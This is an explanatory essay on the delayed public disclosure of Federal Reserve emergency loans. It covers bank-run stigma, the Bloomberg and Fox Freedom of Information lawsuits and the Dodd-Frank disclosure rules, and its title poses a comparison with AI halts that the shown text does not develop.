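# Delayed disclosure of emergency central bank loans, and whether a similar delay would suit AI halts

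## Emergency central bank loans and who learns of them

A lender of last resort, usually the central bank, lends to banks when private lenders have stopped. A bank that is sound but short of cash pledges some of its loans or bonds as collateral, receives cash, and repays it once the shortage has passed. In the United States the lender is the Federal Reserve, which consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks. Congress created it in 1913 to relieve banking panics by "furnishing an elastic currency", a phrase from the founding Act quoted in the Atlanta Fed's *How Should the Federal Reserve Deal with Future Financial Stresses?* (2026).

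Emergency central bank loans work only if the borrowing bank's creditors stay calm, and news of the loan may alarm them. But the money comes from a public body, so the public has a claim to know who received it. Delayed disclosure is a compromise in which the borrower's name and loan terms are published after a fixed period set in advance. United States law has required it since 2010, with delays of one to two years. A similar conflict can arise over an AI halt, which is a decision by a developer or an authority to stop training, testing or releasing an AI system because of a danger.

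### Why a sound bank can run out of cash

Banks take deposits that customers may withdraw at any time and put most of the money into loans that come due years later. *Federal Reserve*, a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on emergency lending, distinguishes insolvent banks, which owe more than they own, from illiquid banks, which may own enough to cover their debts but cannot turn it into cash by the time creditors ask. In a panic, creditors cannot tell the two apart, so both lose their funding.

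In a run, depositors or other creditors rush to withdraw their money because each fears being too late. The fear is reasonable, since those who withdraw first get their money in full. Runs can also happen very fast. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, lost a quarter of its deposits on 9 March 2023 and stood to lose another 62 per cent the next day, when regulators closed it, according to *Central Bank Lending Lessons from the 2023 Bank Crisis* (Sablik, 2024).

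An invented example shows how a central bank loan can keep a bank solvent. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $95 million and holds $10 million in cash and $95 million in loans that its customers will repay in full over several years. Its assets exceed its debts by $10 million. In one week depositors ask for $40 million, so the bank needs $30 million more than it has in cash. If hurried buyers will pay only 70 cents on the dollar, it has to sell about $43 million of loans at a loss of about $13 million. That loss exceeds its $10 million margin, so the bank becomes insolvent. If the central bank instead lends it $30 million and takes $40 million of its customer loans as collateral, the bank pays some interest and keeps the rest of its margin. Bankers call the gap between the value of the collateral and the size of the loan a haircut.

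An emergency loan to one bank also benefits others. A forced sale lowers the price of similar assets everywhere, as Sablik points out, and so can spread the run to other banks. The classic rule, from the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot, is that a central bank should lend freely, against good collateral, at a penalty rate.

### The discount window and the emergency facilities

One of the Federal Reserve's two ways of lending is its discount window, a standing facility that makes short-term loans to banks against collateral. To borrow, a bank signs a legal agreement, pledges collateral to its regional Reserve Bank and requests the loan. If it has signed and pledged in advance, the money can arrive within minutes, according to the Dallas Fed. Since 2003 the window has offered primary credit to strong banks and secondary credit, on stricter terms, to others, according to *Liquidity Resiliency,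 Financial Stability, and the Role of the Federal Reserve*, a speech by the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision (Bowman 2026). Banks hardly use the window in ordinary times because they can borrow privately, but in the week after the run on Silicon Valley Bank began, primary credit outstanding rose from $4.6 billion to $152.9 billion.

An emergency facility is a temporary lending programme under Section 13(3), which Congress added to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932 for "unusual and exigent circumstances". The section allows loans to firms that are not banks. The Congressional Research Service counts 123 loans to nonfinancial firms between 1932 and 1936, worth a total of $1.5 million, and no further credit to nonbanks until 2008. By November of that year, $710 billion was outstanding. Some of it went through facilities open to a whole class of borrowers, such as securities dealers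 or issuers of short-term company debt, and some supported single firms that the Federal Reserve thought too big to fail, including the insurer AIG. A later facility, the Bank Term Funding Program, opened in March 2023 and lent against government bonds at their face value, although their market price had fallen.

### How a loan can frighten creditors

Stigma is a bank's reluctance to borrow from the central bank because being seen to borrow may make it look weak. At an event reported by Sablik, William Demchak, head of the American bank PNC, said that on the day a bank draws on the window for anything but a test, "you effectively have told the world you failed."

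The reasoning behind this is circular, even if everyone involved reasons correctly. If only desperate banks borrow, a depositor who learns of a loan rightly concludes that the borrower is desperate and withdraws their money. Sound banks foresee this and don't borrow, so it remains true that only desperate banks do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it briefly, as quoted in the ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators set sights on liquidity coverage ratio reform* (2026): if banks borrow there only in desperate times, "then going to the window signals that things are really bad". The effect therefore depends on which banks borrow as well as on disclosure. If hundreds of healthy banks borrowed routinely every month, a depositor would learn very little from seeing a bank's name on the list.

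For decades the Federal Reserve discouraged banks from using its discount window to fund their daily business. Its vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said in 2024 that this had sown the seeds of stigma, as American Banker's *Fed vice chair* reported. Bagehot's penalty rate also adds to stigma, since a rate that keeps healthy banks away leaves mostly unhealthy ones. Madigan (2009), a senior Federal Reserve official who had watched many banks refuse discount window credit early in the financial crisis, thought Bagehot had probably not foreseen this problem. The Congressional Research Service writes that stigma was largely not a problem in 2008, but it was describing the emergency facilities, while Madigan was describing the discount window. Stigma seems to attach to the particular lending facility more than to the lender.

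Banks fear the opinion of their supervisors as well as their depositors. The Congressional Research Service's 2024 briefing *Federal Reserve’s Discount Window* reports that almost 40 per cent of the domestic banks in a survey said their supervisors' disapproval made them reluctant to use the discount window. No rule about publication can reduce this reluctance, since supervisors may know of the loan anyway.

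### Between secret and public

A central bank can reveal some facts about an emergency loan and withhold others, and it can tell different people at different times. People often argue about these loans as if the only choice were between secrecy and openness.

The least a central bank can disclose is that a lending programme exists. Aggregate disclosure adds lending totals, and sometimes the number of borrowers or the kinds of collateral they posted, without naming them. Named disclosure identifies each borrowing bank and gives the amount, date, interest rate and collateral for its loan. A legislative committee or government auditor can receive names in confidence that depositors never see. Any of this information can be released on the day of the loan or years later. Huther (2025), in an analysis for the American Bankers Association, notes that the public learned the totals for the spring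 2023 lending that same year but the individual loans only in 2025.

The lender does not fully control who learns of a loan. Borrowers can disclose their own loans, and during past crises the Federal Reserve has persuaded large banks to announce that they had borrowed, hoping to make borrowing respectable. Published totals can also reveal more than intended. Bowman says that markets could detect a bank's borrowing from weekly aggregate figures.

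Before Congress changed the law in 2010, the Federal Reserve was already some way from either end of the range.

| Information | Practice in 2008 and 2009 |
|---|---|
| Existence and rules of each facility | Public |
| Total outstanding in each facility | Public every week |
| Kinds of collateral acceptable at the window | Public |
| Terms of emergency assistance, and the reasons for it | To congressional committees within seven days, from October 2008 |
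| Names of single firms in the big rescues | Public when the rescue was announced |
| Names of all other borrowers, with their loans and collateral | Withheld, with no date for release |

The weekly totals came out in the H.4.1 release, the Federal Reserve's balance sheet report. Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, described the arrangements to a House committee in February 2009. In that testimony, *Federal Reserve programs to strengthen credit markets and the economy* (Bernanke, 2009), he promised a review that would presume the public has a right to know, so that the Federal Reserve would have to justify each thing it withheld. Later that year he offered to disclose how many institutions were borrowing and what kind of collateral they posted, but not their names, according to American Banker's *Fed Pledges to Disclose More About Its Lending*.

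In 2009 Congress let the Government Accountability Office, its own auditor, examine emergency help to single firms, but not the broad emergency facilities or ordinary lending. The Federal Reserve's secrecy may not have been unusual. Robert Giuffra, the banks' lawyer, told WNYC Studios that he knew of no central bank in a developed country that disclosed its loans bank by bank. The news agency Bloomberg was by then suing for that disclosure.

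### The case for names and the case against

People who want borrowers named usually argue first that public money is at risk. Taxpayers are exposed to the central bank's losses, and Willkie (2010), the law firm that acted for Bloomberg, argued that the crisis had made the public an involuntary investor in the nation's banks. The Federal Reserve's defenders can reply that borrowers repaid all the emergency credit of the crisis with interest, and that the Federal Reserve earned more than $30 billion. But this was known only afterwards, and the Congressional Research Service accepts that some of the programmes had weaker safeguards than the discount window. In some of them, the borrower could stop repaying and leave the lender with only the collateral.

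But the use of public money is a stronger reason to publish the loans' totals and terms than to publish the borrowers' names. The Research Service judges that aggregate figures would answer most questions about risk, profit and subsidy. For example, CEPR (2011), a Washington research centre, accused the Federal Reserve of lending trillions of dollars at below-market rates. The Research Service calls that charge incorrect because the loans' rates were above market rates, which monetary policy had itself pushed down. It concedes that a subsidy was more likely in two facilities that paid investors and banks to buy other people's debt. Both sides could argue most of this without knowing who had borrowed.

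Outsiders, however, need the borrowers' names to spot possible favouritism or rule it out. One facility in 2008 lent to banks so that they would buy short-term debt from money market funds, and 92 per cent of its credit passed through two banks, JPMorgan Chase and State Street. That concentration could suggest favouritism, but it has an innocent explanation, since both were among the three largest firms that kept the accounts of such funds.

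Publishing borrowers' names also makes it possible to check the central bank's lending for mistakes. A central bank is supposed to lend to solvent banks, but in a crisis it has to judge solvency within days, while asset prices are falling. Suppose the loans held by the bank in the earlier example were worth 15 per cent less than their face value. The bank was then insolvent by $4.25 million before the run began. The central bank's loan lets depositors withdraw the first $40 million in full, and its collateral ensures that the central bank is repaid with interest. The depositors who stayed, or whoever insures them, bear the whole shortfall. This is nearly 8 per cent of their money, whereas sharing the loss equally among all depositors would have cost each of them 4.5 per cent. We therefore can't tell from a record of full repayment whether the central bank judged solvency well, and this seems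 to me the best argument for publishing loans one by one.

Opponents of naming borrowers point to two separate harms. The first is to the current borrower, whose depositors may run when they read its name. *Secrecy and Moral Hazard* (The Baseline Scenario, 2009) found the Federal Reserve's arguments weak but agreed that immediate naming could do this. *Clearing House Association Joins Board of Governors of the Fed. v. Bloomberg* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) records that the banks' association gave a court the example of a bank that suffered in the early 1990s after rumours that it had used the discount window. The association was an interested party, and its example also counts against secrecy, because the Federal Reserve was not publishing names at the time and its silence had not protected that bank.

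The second harm is to future borrowers. Banks that expect to be named will borrow too late or not at all, so the lender of last resort will have no takers when the financial system most needs its loans. The American Economic Association quotes Bernanke making both points in 2009, when he said that releasing names "in real-time" would have undermined the lending and the confidence of investors and borrowers.

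Delay affects these considerations differently. A depositor who learns of a loan two years later, when the bank has long since repaid it, has little reason to run. Favouritism is still just as visible, and a misjudgement of solvency is probably easier to see, because by then the bank has either recovered or failed. But the public loses the chance to stop a bad programme while it is still lending, unless legislators who learn the names in confidence do so on its behalf. The effect of delay on the second harm is harder to settle by argument. A bank deciding whether to borrow knows that its name will come out eventually, and it may mind that a great deal or hardly at all. The Congressional Research Service says only that delay "mitigates, but does not eliminate" the concerns. The case for the American compromise depends on an empirical question, which is whether delay keeps most of the accountability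 while removing most of the harm.

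## The lawsuits that made the Federal Reserve name its borrowers

Bloomberg requested the borrowers' names under the Freedom of Information Act, a 1966 law that lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. In court, the agency has to prove that an exemption applies, and the judge owes its opinion no deference. The Federal Reserve's Board relied mainly on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". Radez's law review article *The Freedom of Information Act Exemption 4* explains that Congress wanted firms to keep giving the government reliable information, so it protected them from rivals who might read it. Two lawsuits tested whether the exemption also covers central bank loans. They had opposite results at first, and an appeals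 court then decided both on the same day.

### The requests and the refusals

Craig Torres, a Bloomberg reporter, sent the first request on 7 April 2008. He asked which securities backed the Federal Reserve's loan supporting JPMorgan Chase's takeover of Bear Stearns, a failing securities firm. The Federal Reserve Board's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendant's Motion* (2009) records a broader request that his colleague Mark Pittman sent on 21 May, which became the subject of the court dispute. Pittman asked about lending between 4 April and 20 May through the discount window and three temporary programmes. The Term Auction Facility auctioned longer loans to banks. The Primary Dealer Credit Facility made overnight loans to the securities dealers that trade with the New York Fed, and the Term Securities Lending Facility lent those dealers Treasury securities for 28 days.

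Pittman was mostly interested in collateral. The 2009 ruling in *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve*, by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, reproduces the eleven items he requested, which included the size of the haircuts, any changes in them over time, and the securities the lenders had refused, with the reasons.

The Board found 231 pages that answered part of the request, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition*, filed at the Supreme Court in February 2011. These were its Remaining Term Reports, which Board staff compiled from Reserve Bank data. They listed each loan's borrower, amount, programme, start date and due date, but not its collateral. The regional Reserve Banks held the collateral details, and the Board took the view that a request to the Board was not a request to them. The lawsuit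 therefore came to be more about names and amounts than about the valuations Pittman wanted.

Bloomberg sued in Manhattan on 7 November 2008, before the Board had formally answered its two requests. The Board refused both in December. In its complaint, Courthouse News reported, Bloomberg called taxpayers "the ultimate counterparty for the collateral" and objected that nobody had told them what the collateral was or who had valued it.

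Fox News Network sent two similar requests the same month. It wanted the names of all borrowers since August 2007, and the loan amounts and collateral for September and October 2008, when the crisis was at its worst. The Board had already handled nineteen overlapping requests from others. The Board found 6,186 pages covered by Fox's requests and refused to release any of them.

### The Board's evidence of harm

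In the Bloomberg case, the Board supported its refusal with sworn declarations from five officials. Brian Madigan, head of its monetary affairs division, was one of them and described the window as "an emergency, back-up source of liquidity" for banks that lack other options.

Federal Reserve officials argued that disclosure could stigmatize even healthy banks. *Fox News Network, LLC v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve* (Hellerstein, 2009) quotes two examples from Susan McLaughlin of the New York Fed. A bank may need a loan because a customer has asked to borrow an unexpectedly large sum, or because a major depositor is making payments to others. Outsiders who learn of the loan but not the reason may suspect that the bank is hiding a financial problem. Her colleague Lorie Logan made a similar point about securities dealers and called anonymity "crucial" for them. The Board also feared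 that a list of each dealer's collateral would show rivals what the dealer held and how it traded.

Like Bernanke, the Board also warned that future borrowers, even healthy ones, would avoid the Federal Reserve's loans. The Federal Reserve would then lose a means of steadying markets and controlling short-term interest rates, both jobs Congress had given it.

The Department of Justice later called this evidence unrebutted, although Bloomberg had filed the *Declaration of Sharon Brown-Hruska* against the Board's motion. But the main weakness of the Board's evidence was that it consisted largely of predictions by the lender's own officials, who were well placed to know how banks behave but had just as much reason to want the lending kept private.

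### Two judges in one courthouse

Alvin Hellerstein, the judge in the Fox case, believed the officials and ruled for the Board in July 2009. He held that the borrower's name, the sum it needed and the collateral it offered all originated with the borrower, regardless of which office later entered them in a table. He thought rumours and runs were a real danger because the economy was still fragile. He also accepted that publicity would deter future borrowers, and concluded that the Board could withhold details of "even loans paid months ago".

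Hellerstein had to distinguish a 1987 case in which a judge in Buffalo ruled that the details of government loans to businesses hit by an ice storm and a blizzard were the lending agency's own information. He did so on the ground that the storm borrowers' names were already public and that nobody thought worse of a shop for needing help after a blizzard. This sensibly explains why a discount window loan carries stigma and a storm loan doesn't. It is less clearly relevant to whether the information was "obtained from a person", which depends on where it came from. Hellerstein seems to have decided where the information came from by considering how sensitive it was.

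Loretta Preska, who heard the Bloomberg case, ruled the other way on 24 August 2009. She agreed that the names came from the borrowers but thought the Reserve Banks had generated everything else, and she found none of the information confidential. In her view, looking weak to competitors and shareholders is a risk every firm in a market runs. She dismissed the Board's fears as "conjecture, without evidence of imminent harm", according to The News Media & The Law's *Federal Reserve locks vault on bailout records* (2009).

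Preska also read competitive harm narrowly, as harm caused by rivals using the information, as when one manufacturer reads another's price list. In a run, the harm comes from depositors and other creditors withdrawing their money, so even a well-proved danger of a run would have fitted that definition poorly. Her ruling is therefore little evidence of how likely a run was.

Fox's lawyer, Steven Mintz, offered some evidence that banks could survive bad news. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve had published stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a deep recession. The results showed that large banks needed more capital, and no runs followed. This comparison gives Fox only limited support, because the tests covered a group of the largest banks, and being on that list did not show that a bank had sought help, as taking an emergency loan does.

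Preska ordered the Board to produce the reports within five business days and to search files at the New York Fed. According to Justia's docket for *Bloomberg L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, the Board obtained a stay while it appealed, and on 17 September she let the Clearing House Association, a group of large banks, join the case. The association said its members had borrowed on the clear understanding that no one would publish their names.

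It also offered examples, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance records. Some banks had paid very high rates for overnight loans in the private market to avoid being seen at the discount window, and Northern Rock had suffered Britain's first bank run since Victorian times. These examples were closer to evidence of actual behaviour than the officials' forecasts were. But the banks had joined the case only after the Board lost, and The News Media & The Law noted that an appeals court would not consider new evidence.

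### Why a loan's terms do not come from the borrower

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, decided both cases on 19 March 2010. Bloomberg won again, and Fox won for the first time. Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs wrote both opinions for a three-judge panel.

| Issue | Hellerstein, July 2009 | Preska, August 2009 | Second Circuit, March 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the loan details come from the borrower? | Yes | Only the name | No |
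| Would disclosure cause borrowers competitive harm? | Yes | The Board had not shown it | Not decided |
| May an agency withhold records to protect a programme? | Yes | No | No |
| Must the Board search files at the Reserve Banks? | No | Yes, if they count as Board records | Yes, if they count as Board records |

*Bloomberg, L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (Jacobs, 2010) lists three conditions that must all be met for an agency to withhold information under Exemption 4. The information must be a trade secret or be commercial or financial. The agency must have obtained it from a person, a term that includes companies but excludes federal agencies. And it must be privileged or confidential. Bloomberg conceded that the information was financial, and Jacobs noted that this was why Bloomberg wanted it.

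He decided the case on the second condition. He agreed that a lender obtains information from a bank that fills in a loan application, but Bloomberg had asked for records of the loans that the Reserve Banks made. A loan does not exist until a Reserve Bank agrees to lend, he reasoned, so the record of it describes something the Reserve Bank did, and an agency cannot obtain information about the government's own acts from an outsider. Jacobs accepted that a reader could infer from the loan that the bank had asked for the money and found the terms acceptable, but he held that this did not turn the government's record into information obtained from the bank.

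The Board's chief argument against this was that the Reserve Banks had nothing to decide. If a bank asked for $50 million overnight and always received it, the record of the loan would contain only what the bank itself had supplied. Jacobs found that the facts did not support this. He cited Madigan, the Board's own witness, who had written that Reserve Bank staff "review the request, verify collateral and, if approved, enter the loan" in their accounts. A lender that must approve a loan can also refuse it. The staff also judged whether the collateral was acceptable, even if borrowers could usually guess the answer. Jacobs added that the argument would fail even if every request succeeded, because even an automatic loan does not exist until the Reserve Bank grants it.

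The government never accepted this reading. The Department of Justice argued that a list of borrowers shows who applied, that banks supply their own names, and that other courts had protected similar records, such as a government bank's files on export insurance. It had a point about the names, on which even Preska had agreed with the Board. Oddly, the holding also means that Exemption 4 may protect a bank's name and the sum it wants on the application form, but not the same name and sum on the list of loans a day later. The distinction is easier to defend given that the Act exists to let citizens see what their government does, which includes approving a loan but not filling in a bank's application.

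As a fallback, the Board argued that it had obtained the reports' contents from the twelve Reserve Banks, which were "persons". Jacobs did not decide whether a Reserve Bank is a person or an agency, because the argument failed on the third condition, confidentiality. Courts at the time treated information as confidential if its release would substantially harm the competitive position of whoever supplied it, and the Board had not tried to show that the Reserve Banks had any competitors.

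The second opinion, Jacobs (2010), in *Fox News Network, LLC v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve*, dealt with the files the Board had declined to search. Only the Reserve Banks have the legal power to make these loans, so their lending records do not automatically belong to the Board. But under the Board's own regulations, some files that Reserve Banks keep for "administrative reasons" count as Board records, and the court ordered the Board to search those. The search mattered most for information about collateral, which the Remaining Term Reports left out. Jacobs sent the case back to Hellerstein to decide whether the Board had to release what it found.

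### The program effectiveness test

Jacobs still had to address the Board's claim that disclosure would damage its work. Under the program effectiveness test, which federal appeals courts in Boston and Washington had adopted, an agency may treat information as confidential if withholding it helps the agency carry out its legal duties. If the Second Circuit had adopted the test too, the Board could have argued that disclosure endangered the financial system as a whole, without having to show that it caused anyone competitive harm.

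The court refused. Jacobs called the arguments about harm to borrowers and the banking system "plausible, and forcefully made", but he objected to letting the agency judge them. Courts ordinarily defer to an agency's view of its own mission, so an exemption that depended on the mission would let the agency withhold whatever it believed harmful to disclose. He also objected to a version in which the agency first had to persuade a judge, because Congress had put no such exemption in the statute.

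Jacobs relied on *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill*, a 1979 Supreme Court case in which the Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee claimed a general power to delay the release of internal memoranda whenever immediate release would weaken its policy. The committee based this claim on Exemption 5, which protects certain letters and memoranda within and between agencies. The Supreme Court answered that the argument "proves too much", since it would let an agency withhold any memorandum by appealing to efficiency or the public interest. Jacobs thought the program effectiveness test amounted to the same argument.

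The history of the Freedom of Information Act supports Jacobs. Radez recounts that under the earlier law agencies could withhold records in the public interest or for good cause, and that Congress passed the Act partly to close those loopholes. The Department of Justice replied that the test was much narrower than the power claimed in *Merrill*. It applied only to commercial or financial information from outsiders, and an agency had to identify a particular interest and produce evidence of how disclosure would damage it. That is a fair answer to the worry that an agency could withhold anything, but it does not really answer Jacobs's other point, that Congress had written a list of exemptions and this was not on it. He concluded that the Board should ask Congress to amend the statute if it wanted such an exemption.

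### The end of the case

In May 2010 the Board and the Clearing House asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in August the court refused. Between those dates Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which set a fixed delay for naming future borrowers but did not affect pending lawsuits. The Act also required the Board to publish details of the crisis programmes, which it did in December. After that, only the discount window loans of spring 2008 remained in dispute between Bloomberg and the Board.

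The Clearing House asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Federal Reserve declined to join it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The government's lawyers told the court that Jacobs had been wrong about both the origin of the information and the program effectiveness test, but still advised it not to take the case. They said Congress had settled the matter for all later loans, so a ruling would affect little beyond the records at hand. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the Board released the discount window records on 31 March 2011.

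By then the loans Pittman had asked about were nearly three years old. The statute Congress adopted as a compromise would have required their publication after about two years, had it applied to them. Bloomberg won at every stage, but the litigation still kept the borrowers' names secret for longer than the statute would have.

### What the courts left undecided

The appeals court never ruled on whether publication would hurt the banks that had borrowed. Jacobs held that the information did not come from them, so he did not need to decide whether it was confidential. Radez criticises the court for putting off a hard question about corporate reputation that was bound to return. Only the two trial judges made findings on the harm to banks, and they disagreed, so the case does not establish whether naming borrowers is safe or dangerous.

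The Supreme Court has since changed the third condition. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), it replaced the requirement of substantial competitive harm with the ordinary meaning of "confidential", which depends on whether the owner of the information customarily keeps it private. A bank that tells nobody about its discount window loans would meet this test more easily, and Preska's finding that the Board had not proved competitive harm would no longer decide the case. The ruling did not change the second condition, on which the "obtained from" holding rests. Information that the government generated itself fails that condition even if everyone has kept it secret.

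*Argus Leader* weakens Jacobs's answer to the Board's fallback argument that the information came from the Reserve Banks. He rejected that argument because the Reserve Banks faced no competitive harm. A court today could not reject it on that ground alone, and might have to decide whether a Reserve Bank is a person or an agency. This hardly matters for discount window loans made since July 2010, because the Dodd-Frank Act governs their disclosure. It could matter to other public lenders that have no such statute.

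The courts also did not decide whether the Board could lawfully have published the names after a delay of its own choosing, because the Board had claimed an exemption with no end date. Jacobs's reasoning suggests it could not, since he relied on the passage in *Merrill* that rejects a general power to delay. But the Supreme Court also said in *Merrill* that Exemption 5 might permit a slight delay if immediate release would significantly harm the government's monetary functions or commercial interests.

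The Board invoked Exemption 5 before both trial judges but dropped it on appeal, which left it with only an exemption that the court held did not cover its loans. Even under Exemption 5, it would have had to interpret "slight" very loosely to justify a delay of one or two years, and a delay that long needed an act of Congress.

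## What the law has required since 2010

In March 2010, the Second Circuit told the Federal Reserve's Board to take its fears about disclosure to Congress, which was already working on the subject. The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's overhaul of financial regulation after the crisis, became law on 21 July. Section 1109 required the Federal Reserve to name most of its crisis borrowers by 1 December that year. Section 1103 set the delay for naming later borrowers, and Section 1101 required reports to Congress on emergency lending in the meantime.

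### The publication of December 2010

Section 1109 was a one-time order that grew out of an amendment by Senator Bernie Sanders, which the Senate adopted 96 to 0 in May 2010. On 1 December that year, the Federal Reserve published details of more than 21,000 transactions, by its own count, on its website. They dated from 1 December 2007 to 21 July 2010 and included loans from the emergency facilities and the Term Auction Facility, purchases of mortgage-backed securities, and swap lines, through which the Federal Reserve lent dollars to foreign central banks.

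Congress chose a single date for disclosure, so the wait varied by borrower. A firm that borrowed in December 2007 had three years before its name became public, while one that borrowed in the last days of the period would have had little more than four months.

Section 1109 did not cover ordinary discount window loans, and Section 1103 covers only those made after 21 July 2010, so neither required disclosure of the discount window loans made during the crisis. Without the Bloomberg and Fox lawsuits, the public would not have learned who took those loans, although it would still have learned who used the new facilities of 2008.

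### The delay for later loans

The permanent rule is in *Enumerated powers*, the section of the U.S. Code that lists what the Board may and must do. It sets a different delay for each kind of lending. The Board must publish the details of a discount window loan on the last day of the eighth calendar quarter after the quarter in which it made the loan. The same delay applies to open market operations, the trades in securities by which the Federal Reserve steers interest rates, when the other party is not a government body. For an emergency facility, the Board must publish the details one year after it ends the facility's authorisation.

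The law now requires fewer details than the Federal Reserve had to give in 2010. The Federal Reserve's page *Credit and Liquidity Programs and the Balance Sheet* sets out the 2010 requirements.

| Item | One-time publication, December 2010 | Loans since 21 July 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower's name | Required | Required |
| Amount | Required | Required |
| Interest rate | Required | Required |
| Collateral | Required | Types and amounts required |
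| Date of the loan | Required | Not listed in the statute |
| Repayment period | Required | Not listed |
| Limits on executive pay or dividends | Required | Not listed |
| Reason for the facility | Required | Not listed |

Some of these omissions matter little, because the Federal Reserve's quarterly files on the discount window give loan dates anyway, and the Board separately reports its reasons for an emergency facility to Congress. But the list would have disappointed Mark Pittman, the Bloomberg reporter, who mostly wanted to know how the lenders had valued the collateral. The Board must now publish the types and amounts of collateral a bank pledged, but it need not publish the haircuts or name the securities it turned away. A reader can therefore learn that a bank borrowed $50 million against $80 million of commercial property loans, but not whether $80 million was a sensible valuation.

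The statute also protects people who never dealt with the Federal Reserve. If a bank pledges home loans, the Board need not reveal personal information about the homeowners.

The Board's Chair may release the details early after deciding that this would serve the public interest and would not harm the lending. Nobody at the Federal Reserve may postpone the release. The Board must name a bank when its date arrives, even if the bank is still in trouble, unless Congress passes a new law.

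### Two loans from March 2023

Suppose a bank borrowed from the discount window on 10 March 2023, the day regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank. The loan falls in the first quarter of 2023, and the eighth quarter after that is January to March 2025. The Board therefore had to name the bank on 31 March 2025, two years and three weeks after the loan.

Because the delay is counted in quarters, the wait varies slightly with the date of the loan. A bank that borrowed on 1 January 2023 would also have gone unnamed until 31 March 2025, nearly two years and three months later. For a bank that borrowed on 31 March 2023, the wait would have been exactly two years. By the same count, the date for the earliest loans under the Act was 30 September 2012, and the Federal Reserve dates its first release of discount window names to that month.

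Suppose another bank borrowed on 15 March 2023 from the Bank Term Funding Program, an emergency facility that had opened that week. When the public learns the bank's name depends on when the Board ended the facility's authorisation, not on when the bank borrowed. The facility stopped making new loans on 11 March 2024. If the Board ended the authorisation that day, publication was due a year later, on 11 March 2025, which fits Huther's account of when the individual loans became public.

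Congress provided for facilities that stop lending while their authorisation continues. Under the U.S. Code, a facility that has made no loans for 24 months counts as terminated even if the Board takes no action. Had the Board left the Bank Term Funding Program's authorisation in place, it would have lapsed in March 2026, and the borrowers' names would have been published in March 2027. The bank in the example would then have gone unnamed for four years instead of two.

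Even that limit applies only once lending stops. If the Board kept a facility open for five years, its first borrower would stay unnamed for at least six years and perhaps eight. The Board therefore has some control over the delay for emergency facilities, but it can only shorten the delay for the discount window.

The disclosure delay for a facility can also be short. The Bank Term Funding Program lent for up to a year, so a bank that took a one-year loan on the program's last day, 11 March 2024, would have had until 11 March 2025 to repay it. On the earlier of the two possible disclosure dates, the Federal Reserve would have published the bank's name the day the loan fell due.

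### Reports to Congress before the names come out

Under Section 1101, the Board must report to the House and Senate committees that oversee it within seven days of authorising emergency assistance. The report must include the justification for the assistance, its recipients, amount, date and terms, the collateral, and the expected cost to taxpayers. Every 30 days after that, the Board must update the committees on the collateral's value, the income from the loans and the expected cost.

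The Chair can ask in writing for the borrowers' names, the amount each one borrowed, and details that would identify the collateral to stay confidential. Only the chairs and the senior minority members of the two committees may then see this information.

These reports reveal less about borrowers than the list of contents suggests. According to the Federal Reserve's summary of the Act, every emergency facility since 2010 has needed the Treasury Secretary's approval and has had to be open to a broad class of borrowers. The Board can no longer set up a facility for one firm, as it did for AIG. A broad facility may not have lent to anyone a week after the Board authorises it, so there may be no names to report. The monthly updates are mostly about collateral and cost.

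The law requires no such report for the discount window. Section 1102 of the Act lets the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examine discount window lending as well as the broad emergency facilities, but the auditor may not reveal the borrowers' names, even to Congress, until the Board has published them. For about two years, no legislator has a right under these sections to know which banks have used the window. If the lending is going wrong, only the Federal Reserve's own staff and the auditor could notice in time.

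Congress gave a few of its members confidential access to borrowers' names for emergency facilities, but not for ordinary lending. This weakens the argument that legislators with such access can act on the public's behalf.

### The exemption the court had refused

Under the U.S. Code, the details of a loan "shall be confidential, including for purposes of section 552(b)(3)", until the release date. Section 552(b)(3) is Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers information that another federal statute protects. If a journalist asked today for the names of last month's discount window borrowers, the Federal Reserve would refuse, and a court would uphold the refusal.

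Congress thus used Exemption 3 to give the Federal Reserve the protection that the Second Circuit had denied it, rather than widening Exemption 4, under which the Board had lost, or adopting the program effectiveness test. Under Exemption 3, the Board has to show only that the information is of the kind Congress described and that the release date has not arrived. Who created the record of a loan does not matter, and judges do not have to decide whether disclosure would cause a bank run.

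The new protection also answers Jacobs's objection to letting an agency judge the harm of disclosure for itself, because Congress made that judgement, for one class of records and for a limited time. The Federal Reserve can decide only whether to publish sooner.

The protection is broader than the duty to publish in one respect, because it covers "information concerning the transactions", a phrase that seems wide enough to include haircuts, which the Board never has to publish. But the protection expires on the release date. After that, a requester could presumably ask for the haircuts on a two-year-old loan, and the Board would need another exemption to withhold them. The Second Circuit's ruling that a loan's terms do not come from the borrower would then be relevant again.

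Congress also required the Board's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, to study how the new exemption affected public access to information and recommend whether to keep it. The study was due in January 2013, 30 months after the Act. The first discount window names had come out only the previous September, and no new emergency facility opened until 2020. The study therefore came too early to show how banks behave in a crisis when they know that their names will eventually be published.

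### Why one year and two years

Federal Reserve officials had accepted the principle of delayed disclosure before the appeals court ruled. In testimony prepared for a House committee in February 2010, Ben Bernanke said he would support a law requiring the release, after an "appropriate delay", of the names of firms that had used the special facilities. He wanted the delay to be long enough that investors would not take a firm's past borrowing as a sign of continuing trouble. He added that it would give firms time to tell investors about the loans in their own annual reports and similar documents.

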